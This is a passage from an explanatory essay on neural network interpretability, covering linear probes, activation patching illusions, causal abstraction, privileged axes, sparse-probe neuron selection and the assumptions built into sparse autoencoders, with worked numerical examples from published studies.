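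The distinction between the decoder's weights and the signal's pattern also matters to anyone who wants to change a network's activity. Adding the pattern, (1, 0), to the two channels raises *s* by 1 and leaves *d* alone. Adding the weights, (1, −1), raises *s* by 2 but also lowers the distractor *d* by 1. "The network's direction for *s*" could therefore mean either the weights needed to read the signal or the pattern needed to write it.

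The conversion gives a correct pattern only if the decoder has isolated the right signal. It also doesn't solve the problem of substitution. If all the ripe apples in a set are red, the pattern for ripeness will include every channel that responds to red.

### Accurate probes that change nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a more extreme mismatch in AI models. They compared two ways of fitting a linear probe to a numerical variable. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, *λ* times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large ones. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight is

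*w* = *c*/(*v* + *λ*/*n*)

where *c* is the component's covariance with the variable, *v* is the variance of activity along it, and *n* is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case where *λ* = 0.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the variable has a standard deviation of 1. One component is nearly silent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is unrelated to the variable. By chance, its covariance with the variable will be around 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001. Its variance is also 0.0001, so least squares gives it a weight of about 1. A component that the network uses, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5. The silent component's large weight does little harm to the probe's predictions, because it multiplies activity that is almost zero, but it turns the probe's direction towards noise. With *λ*/*n* = 0.01, the silent component's weight falls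 to about 0.01 and the other weight barely changes.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open language model, using the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction, they replaced the model's activity along it for one person with its activity for another, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. For comparison, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction to make such swaps succeed, regardless of how well it decodes.

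| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Decoding error | Error after a swap | Angle from DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded best, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the ridge probe's direction halved that error, even though the ridge probe decoded less well. The ridge direction was also close to the DAS direction, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

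Testing on new people would have shown that the least-squares probe in Llama was flawed, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same kind of test would not have revealed the problem in the other network, a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a simple random process. There the least-squares probe decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its direction had almost no effect on the output. Good performance on new data is therefore not enough to show that a probe's direction affects the output.

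Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's penalty, *λ*, by trying about a dozen values and keeping the one that worked best in the swaps, so the probe had an advantage in that same test. They could not have used decoding error on the examples used to fit the probe, because that error is always lower with a smaller penalty. As *λ* grows, the ridge weights turn from the ordinary least-squares weights towards the covariance between the activations and the variable, which for a least-squares decoder is also Haufe's pattern. The swaps worked best with a direction between these two, and the theory does not predict where it lies.

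### Does intervention settle it?

Emneby and colleagues treat intervention as the proper test of whether a network uses a variable, and most interpretability researchers would agree. One way to intervene is to remove the variable, as Yanai Elazar and colleagues did in BERT when they introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could decode a property poorly predicted how much worse BERT's predictions became when that property was removed.

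The repetition is essential because a single deletion can miss other copies of a variable. If two neurons carry identical copies, deleting the one that a probe happens to read leaves the other intact, and the network's behavior doesn't change. An analyst who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network did not need the variable. *Refit the Probe* warns against this mistake in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that other parts of a network can also compensate for a deletion.

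Removal can also make a property seem more important to the model than it is. Deleting everything that predicts a word's part of speech may also delete much of what identifies the word, and BERT would then get worse for a reason unrelated to grammar. Linear removal can also delete too little, because it leaves any nonlinear code in place.

Another kind of intervention, *activation patching*, replaces the variable's value instead of deleting it, as in the birth-year swaps. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network does not normally use that direction. In their simplest example, an input *x* gives three hidden units the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the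 output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 3, which gives hidden units (3, 0, 3), and patch in the value from a run on 7 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This direction combines the unread unit with the silent one. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and 0 in the second, and the patch spreads this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become (5, 2, 3) and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The patch exactly matches the output for 7, but it does so by using variation in the unread unit to switch on a unit that is normally off.

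Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how it does this and found that one particular layer of neurons contributed almost nothing. Yet DAS found a direction in that layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent on average, while patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that no later weights could read, the effect fell from 47 per cent to 13.5. That part should have made no difference if the direction were genuine. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with an effect of 141 per cent before the removal and 128 per cent after it. (Above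 100 per cent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most people would accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The three-unit network partly supports their first argument. When the input is 3, the activity along the supposedly illusory direction is 3/√2. The output weights that activity by √2, so the direction contributes 3, which is the entire output. The contributions from all perpendicular directions cancel out. The network could therefore be described along rotated axes, where this direction carries the signal, one of the other two is unread and the other is silent.

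Makelov and colleagues concede this about the toy network in a footnote, but reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as a layer of neurons and the residual stream. This is a good reason to prefer their account of GPT-2, though it depends on knowing which parts of the network are separate, and the successful patch alone could not have shown that. They also consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. The birth-year swaps took place there, so this is mildly reassuring about those results.

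### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a direction or a flat subspace. More ambitious studies try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They use an *alignment map* to translate between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. The analyst changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two still give the same output. If the outputs always match, the algorithm counts as a *causal abstraction* of the network. The definition doesn't require the map to be linear, but most researchers use a linear one.

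In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, almost any network that solves a task will match any algorithm that solves it. Passing the test is then almost no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. For example, one algorithm might add three numbers by starting with the first two, and another by starting with the last two. With a sufficiently flexible map, the same network would match both.

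The theorem has five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Different inputs must produce different hidden states in every layer, which is close to the assumption Pimentel and colleagues made. Every layer must have hidden states that lead to each possible output, and more of them than this requires. The order of the algorithm's steps must be compatible with the order of the layers, which excludes networks with too few layers for the algorithm. Finally, the network must already give the same answers as the algorithm. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some real input would produce.

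Under these conditions, the map in the proof can work as a lookup table. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can label that state with whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When an intervention requires a new combination of values, the map can assign it a spare hidden state that produces the right output, so the network never has to compute the algorithm's variables.

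Sutter's team also trained a flexible map on language models with random weights, which cannot solve the task with Mary and John. Interventions using this map still succeeded every time. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

This work, which Tiago Pimentel co-wrote, extends his earlier argument from decoding to intervention. An unrestricted probe can find any variable that the input determines, and an unrestricted map can find almost any algorithm that gives the right answers. The theorem does not apply to linear maps because they can fail, as the least-squares probe did on birth years. But relying on linear maps requires assuming that the network's code is linear, and a successful intervention with a more flexible map cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

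## Choosing the axes: neurons, directions and rotations

An analyst who chooses linear readouts must still decide which directions in activation space to examine and name. The neurons' axes are the obvious candidates, but whether a unit looks selective depends on the axes as well as the neural code.

### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

The rotated pair of neurons from the discussion of population geometry shows how. The variables *a* and *b* are each either 1 or −1. The original neurons equal *a* and *b*, and the rotated neurons compute *u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2, with axes at 45 degrees to the original axes.

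| *a* | *b* | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Changing *a* from −1 to 1 raises both rotated units by 1.41, and changing *b* also affects both. A physiologist who tested the units one at a time would therefore find only linear mixed selectivity.

A linear probe can read *a* equally well from the old or the new units. It needs the weights (1, 0) for the old units and (0.71, 0.71) for the new ones, since (*u* + *v*)/√2 = *a*. In general, if a rotation *R* turns the activations *h* into *Rh*, the weights *Rw* give (*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*, so the best linear probe is exactly as accurate as before. Ridge regression is also unaffected, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in this example.

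The sum of the absolute weights does change, from 1 to 1.41. A probe with a penalty on that sum therefore favours codes that line up with the units. Researchers use such probes to pick out individual neurons.

### Why activity alone may not settle it

Recordings sometimes can't show which axes are the right ones. If *a* and *b* are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, the probability of any point depends only on *a*² + *b*², its squared distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change this distance (*u*² + *v*² = *a*² + *b*²), so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation, however many points we record.

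The problem also arises for data that don't form round clouds. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to recover the separate variables behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position, without labels. They proved that this is impossible for arbitrary data, because any set of independent variables can be completely mixed to form infinitely many other such sets that produce the same observations.

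For example, suppose two independent variables are each spread evenly from 0 to 1. We can convert each to a standard Gaussian variable, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new variables are also independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, but each depends on both of the originals.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without the true labels. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that favours one solution, which the theorem does not rule out.

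Every method that returns a definite set of axes therefore relies on some further assumption. The four points in the table above show how much this assumption matters.

| Method | Assumption | Axes it picks for the four points |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | The important directions have the most variance | None, since the variance is 1 in every direction |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | The underlying variables are independent and not Gaussian | *a* and *b* |
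| Sparse dictionary | Only a few entries are active at once | *u* and *v* |

ICA rejects *u* and *v* because they are not independent: whenever *u* is 1.41, *v* has to be 0. A sparse method prefers them for the same reason, since each input then activates one unit instead of two. Both methods work as designed and they disagree completely. (The dictionaries that researchers use on language models also have many more entries than there are neurons, which brings further assumptions.)

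Locatello's theorem applies to someone who has only the observations. Researchers who study an AI model also have its weights and can see how it uses each activation, which may let them choose between sets of axes that fit the observations equally well.

### What the network does to each neuron

If a network only computed weighted sums, we could rotate the axes of any layer and let the next layer's weights rotate them back. But most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so it turns the activity (1, −1) into (1, 0). On the 45-degree axes, the same activity is (0, 1.41), which ReLU would leave unchanged. ReLU's effect therefore depends on the axes, and no later layer can restore the −1 it removed.

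*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis *privileged* if something about the network favors features that line up with it. This pressure may be too weak, and the paper shows that features often fail to line up with a privileged basis.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a direct test of whether the activation function determines the directions around which activations cluster. The experimenters designed activation functions that single out directions other than the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. This is good evidence that the activation function is the cause, because the experiment changed it directly.

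Whether a transformer's activations have a privileged basis depends on where in the network they are. Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which reads the residual stream through one set of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and writes back to the stream through a second set. The numbers between the two sets of weights are the MLP's neurons, and their basis is privileged because the function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such function, so there is much less reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

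Training may still favour some axes in the residual stream. Most language models learn with an algorithm called Adam, which scales the change to each weight separately. Suppose the gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the weights, is (1, 0.1) for two weights. Ordinary gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step moves equally far along both. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into (0.78, 0.64). Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but this step points straight along the old first axis. Gradient descent would take the same path on either set of axes. In 2023, Nelson Elhage and colleagues raised Adam's dependence on the axes as a possible source of favoured axes in the residual stream.

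Biological neurons also have thresholds, so by this reasoning their axes are privileged too. This gives physiologists a better reason to record single neurons than the fact that electrodes happen to do so, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents one thing.

### Looking at the top examples

For a long time researchers judged units by looking at the inputs that activated them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied this test to both single units and random directions, which are random combinations of units. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, the top images for random directions looked as meaningful as those for single units. For example, the top digits for one unit seemed to share a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction seemed to share a loop at the lower left. They concluded that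 the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual units.

The test was too easy to pass. If a network puts similar images close together, the images furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, so a person will find something they share. The result therefore shows that the network groups similar images, but it gives no evidence about the rest of the direction, where most images lie.

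In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a more troubling version of the problem in BERT, the language model from the earlier probing experiments. They looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, then repeated this with other datasets. A neuron that seemed to represent one thing in the first dataset often seemed to represent something unrelated in the next. They called this an *interpretability illusion* and found that it affected random directions as well as neurons.

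"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to each dataset occupying its own region of BERT's activation space. Suppose the sentences furthest along some direction are about football in a collection of news reports and about bad weather in a collection of novels. An analyst with only the news reports would conclude that the direction encodes football, and more sentences from the same source would not expose the error.

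### Rotating the network

*Network Dissection* (2017) counted the concepts that units matched, instead of relying on visual judgement. The researchers used pictures in which people had marked the location of objects, textures and other concepts, and checked whether the places where a unit was most active matched any of them. They then gradually rotated the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and counted how many different concepts the units matched at each stage. The rotated network could still classify images exactly as well, because the next step could undo the rotation. The count fell as the rotation grew, whereas it would have stayed about the same if every direction were equally meaningful. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant fall in two versions of AlexNet, one trained to recognise places and the other objects.

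This is much better evidence than a row of pictures, because the rotation changes only the axes. It still depends on a list of concepts that people chose, so a unit that detects something missing from the list counts as uninterpretable.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, trained pairs of image classifiers and matched units whose responses to the same images were most alike. If the networks had learned similar geometries with arbitrary axes, rotating one network's representation would not affect how well the units matched. Instead, rotation steadily worsened the match in both early and late layers, even when the networks differed in design or had learned from different images. Measures such as representational similarity analysis cannot detect this because they use only the distances between points, which rotation does not change.

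Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues later reported, in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), that favoured axes are consistent between individual brains, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also reported that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the cells downstream. The networks had no information about what faces or food mean to people, so human priorities can't explain why they developed these axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that the constraints of a difficult task may be enough to produce them.

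In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the rotation test on the residual streams of 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they used some sentences to find the most similar unit in another model, then measured the correlation between the two units on the remaining sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher on the models' own axes in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also weakened the match with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Each point in such a scan pools the activity of many neurons, so these figures are not evidence about single neurons.

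The favoured axes mostly develop during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seeds, the advantage over a random rotation averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after it. de Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimizer may contribute, and that some residual coordinates may get their tuning from a few MLP neurons.

They also trained a rotation to maximize the match, and in every model it did much better than the native axes. They call the native axes "partially canonical". I think an analyst loses a little information by ignoring the residual stream's own axes and a lot by reading only along them. The researchers say the native axes come much closer to the best available ones in vision networks and sensory cortex.

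### Removing selective units

A unit with a clear meaning may still be one that the network doesn't need. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit in several image classifiers was for a class, such as cats, using

(*μ*max − *μ*rest)/(*μ*max + *μ*rest)

where *μ*max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and *μ*rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then removed units and measured the loss of accuracy. A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. The units that a researcher would most like to put in a figure were no more important than confusing ones.

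*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) complicates this conclusion by showing that removing a unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could badly damage accuracy on particular classes. With a thousand classes, halving the accuracy on one of them lowers the average by at most 0.05 percentage points.

In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, rather than removing selective units from a finished network. In one network they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and in another, reducing it improved accuracy by about two percentage points. So class-selective units are not necessary for good performance. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse.

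These experiments concern selectivity for the classes that the network has to report. A unit that responds to fur would score low, because many animals have fur, yet it might have a clear meaning. The results are evidence against focusing on the most class-selective units, but much weaker evidence about whether neurons are a good basis for describing the network.

### Neurons chosen by a sparse probe

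Language models have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers often use a probe to select which ones to study. They train the probe with an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and drives most weights to exactly zero. They then keep the neurons whose weights are not zero. In 2025 Gao and colleagues used this method to identify "hallucination neurons", which they linked to a model's tendency to make up answers.

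Probe weights are harder to interpret when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons have almost identical activity and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L1 penalty is |*w*₁| + |*w*₂|, which is 1 whether the probe uses the first neuron, the second or half of each, so chance variation in the training examples determines which one is selected. The ridge penalty, *w*₁² + *w*₂², is smallest when both weights are 0.5, so ridge splits the weight evenly. With ten such neurons, ridge gives each a weight of 0.1, so none stands out.

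Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for hallucination neurons in two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always answered correctly or always got wrong. The probe selected between four and ten of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, depending on the dataset and the run. Those neurons detected hallucinations well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.97) and trivia (0.81), but much less well on a set of web searches (0.63).

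The lists were much less reliable. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers resampled the trivia questions and refitted the probe, two lists of ten would typically share about six neurons. Only one of the ten also ranked among the top ten for a ridge probe. No neuron appeared on the lists for all three datasets, although a probe trained on trivia still worked well on biomedical questions (AUC 0.87). The signal is evidently shared, but which neurons make the list depends partly on chance.

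Switching off the chosen neurons had a small but statistically significant effect. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, compared with a fall to 48.2 per cent when random neurons from the same layers were switched off. The direction of the effect is odd, because removing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate. The list could include neurons that support correct answers, which might explain the fall, but then "hallucination neurons" is a poor name for the list. Cavus and colleagues accept that the neurons detect hallucination and affect accuracy, and reject only the claim that hallucination is located in them.

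### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for neurons. A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Many researchers had built circuits from the entries of sparse autoencoders because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large to be useful.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, which had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated influence, kept the top *k* as the circuit, and replaced every other unit's activity with its average. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains. For completeness, they also removed the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

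According to the paper, earlier comparisons had mistakenly used the MLP's outputs, which the second set of weights produces by mixing the neurons together for the residual stream. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating influence closed most of the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two different words as two, then gave nearly perfect scores, as good as those from a sparse autoencoder's entries. The field had in effect rejected neurons after testing a different set of axes, which lends some support to Cammarata's complaint that early tools were too weak.

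Arora and colleagues then traced how a version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, while changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model give the state instead of its capital.

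The researchers selected the groups by hand, and they admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A small circuit also doesn't imply that each neuron in it has one meaning. The same 200 neurons might do something quite different in a sentence about chemistry.

### What would make neurons the right axes

A nonlinear function on each neuron can lead a network to use the neurons' axes, and rotating the axes can show whether it does. If the axes matter, a readout should need more units after the rotation, as should a circuit that reproduces the same behaviour. De Varda and colleagues tested readouts from the residual stream. In every model, a ridge probe's weights were concentrated on fewer units along the native axes than along random ones. An L1 probe alone can't provide this evidence, because it selects a small set of units on any axes.

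Beating random rotations is a low bar, however, since hardly anyone proposes to interpret a model along random directions. Trained directions are the serious alternative, and the neuron axes in the residual stream did much worse than those. MLP neurons have done better, at least in the verb task, where they matched a sparse autoencoder without any extra training. They are also the actual values the model computes with, whereas a learned dictionary only approximates them. Neurons may well be a good choice inside the MLP but a poor one in the residual stream, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the two.

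Even inside the MLP, the right unit of analysis may be larger than one neuron. If the activations of a dozen neurons rise and fall together and the next layer adds them up, the direction they share explains the model's behaviour better than any one of the neurons does. A sparse probe would select one of the twelve, and would select a different one if given another sample of questions.

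## Sparse autoencoders and the codes they assume

A layer with 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 independent directions, so a language model that kept track of 50,000 things could not give each one its own. It could still represent them all by using directions that overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. A *feature* here is something, such as Arabic text, that the network represents along a direction and that is absent from most inputs.

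### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network with two neurons gives three features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Its activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. If only the first feature is present, the activity is (1, 0). The dot products of this activity with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the readout correctly shows only the first feature.

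If the first two features are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both features are still detectable, but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none are present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

The first neuron's activity rises with the first feature and falls with the other two. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers had hoped single neurons would be the basic units of a network, but found too many of them polysemantic. If superposition is the reason, the analyst has to use the activations to learn a *dictionary*, a list of more directions than there are neurons.

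Superposition differs from nonlinear mixed selectivity, although in both cases single neurons respond to several things. In superposition, the network adds the direction for "red" to the direction for "circle", so changing black to red changes the activity in the same way for every shape. In nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of that change depends on the shape, as in a cell that fires only for red circles. Nonlinear mixing increases the dimensionality of the activity, whereas superposition represents features in fewer dimensions, which makes them interfere with each other. Superposition also doesn't allow a linear readout of the XOR of two features unless the XOR is itself one of the features.

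### The equations and their assumptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary by rebuilding a network's activations. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *f*, then turns *f* into a reconstruction *x̂*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The columns of *W*dec are the dictionary's directions, usually scaled to length 1. Each one is an *entry*, and *f* gives each entry's strength. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible over many activations:

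‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the entries. Each part of the method assumes something about the network's code.

| Part of the SAE | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Decoder | Activity is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature |
| No negative strengths | A feature is absent or present to some degree, never reversed |
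| Squared error | A signal matters in proportion to its size |
| Penalty on strength | Few features are present at once |
| Encoder | One weighted sum and a threshold can detect each feature |

Researchers usually call the entries "features" too, which takes for granted that all five assumptions hold.

Minimising the squared error plus the penalty can remove a weak signal completely. Suppose a feature has strength *s* and its direction is at right angles to every other entry. The best value of *f* minimises (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, so it is *s* − *λ*/2, or 0 if that is negative. When *λ* is 1, the SAE records a feature of strength 3 as 2.5 and a feature of strength 0.4 as absent. The network may still depend on the weaker feature, as Lampinen's network depended on its hard feature. Newer SAEs avoid shrinking strong signals but must still omit some weak ones.

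The penalty can also favour the wrong units. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length √2. Reconstructing that sum from two separate entries incurs a penalty of 2*λ*, while using a single "blue square" entry incurs only 1.41*λ*. The larger dictionary therefore contains what look like nonlinear combinations, even though the network only added colour to shape.

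Some features can't be separated by any setting of *λ*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Similarly, an experimenter who has only ripe red apples can't use them to distinguish ripeness from redness.

### What each encoder can separate

The encoder's assumption is the least obvious of the five. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what it implies for three common designs. Each encoder computes a list *v* of weighted sums, one for each entry, and the ReLU and TopK encoders then replace *v* with the nearest list in a permitted set *S*:

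Π(*v*) = the list *π* in *S* that minimises ‖*π* − *v*‖²

This operation is a *projection*. For ReLU, *S* contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, each list in *S* must also have at most *k* numbers above zero. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Hindupur and colleagues express this by combining ReLU with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones. If *v* is (3, 1, −2, 0.5), ReLU gives (3, 1, 0, 0.5), TopK with *k* = 1 gives (3, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.8 gives (3, 1, 0, 0).

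These rules determine where in activation space an entry can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents mild, moderate and severe pain at distances 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. No ReLU entry can represent moderate pain alone, because any flat boundary that puts it on the active side also puts mild or severe pain there. Whether a TopK entry is active depends on the other entries too, which gives its region a more flexible shape. But these regions still widen from the origin like pyramids, so they mainly separate concepts that lie at different angles. TopK also allows the same number of active entries for every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions.

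Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, that replaces the weighted sums with distances. Each entry in the code has a *prototype*, a learned point in activation space. The encoder multiplies the squared distances from the input to the prototypes by a negative scaling factor, then takes the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add to 1 as the code. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 4, a factor of −1 gives the code (0.75, 0.25, 0), and a factor of −4 gives (1, 0, 0).

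| Design | Where an entry is active | Concepts it separates best | Entries used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can cut off | Varies |
| TopK | Pyramids spreading from the origin | Those at different angles | At most *k* |
| SpaDE | Around a learned point | Those far apart | Varies |

The researchers tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored entries by F1, which is 1 only if an entry is active for all of a concept's points and no others. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster nearer the centre that no line could separate. (An entry active for all of one cluster and two others of equal size would score 0.5.) TopK's five best entries scored fairly low on both clusters,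 while SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both.

A further test used five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no single small *k* worked for all five. The other designs used more entries for clusters with more dimensions, but the less sparse versions of ReLU and JumpReLU began to use the same entries for different clusters.

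SpaDE's success on these clusters is unsurprising, since its designers built it for the properties they were testing. Its results on real activations are more informative. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, its best entries matched parts of speech perfectly. In the vision model DINOv2, its best entries matched ten image classes better than the other designs' entries did, and matched a few classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

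But the categories in both the grammar and the images are mutually exclusive, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on such concepts. Superposition concerns features that occur together, and the sum of two features can lie far from both of their prototypes. SpaDE is therefore better for some codes and probably worse for others. The researchers argue that no SAE design suits every code, and they do not present SpaDE as the best one. Locatello's theorem similarly ruled out a universal method for finding the right axes.

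### The seven days of the week

A list of separate directions cannot express the shape of some variables. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) used SAEs to search for features with more than one dimension, and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle suits this arithmetic because adding two days means moving two-sevenths of the way round, so Saturday plus two reaches Monday without a special rule. These circles are simple examples of a *feature manifold*, a curve or surface in activation space that represents the values of a variable.

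If the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, and the activity contains nothing else, an SAE could describe the circle with four entries, pointing right, left, up and down. On average, it would then use 1.86 entries per day, with a total strength of 1.27. With seven entries, one pointing at each day, it would need only one entry per day, with a strength of 1. Both dictionaries rebuild every day perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the one with a separate entry for each day.

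An encoder can produce this code because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. Monday becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Any two of these codes are equally far apart, so Tuesday is no nearer to Monday than to Friday. Only the angles between the seven decoder directions preserve the order of the days. The cosines of these angles are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

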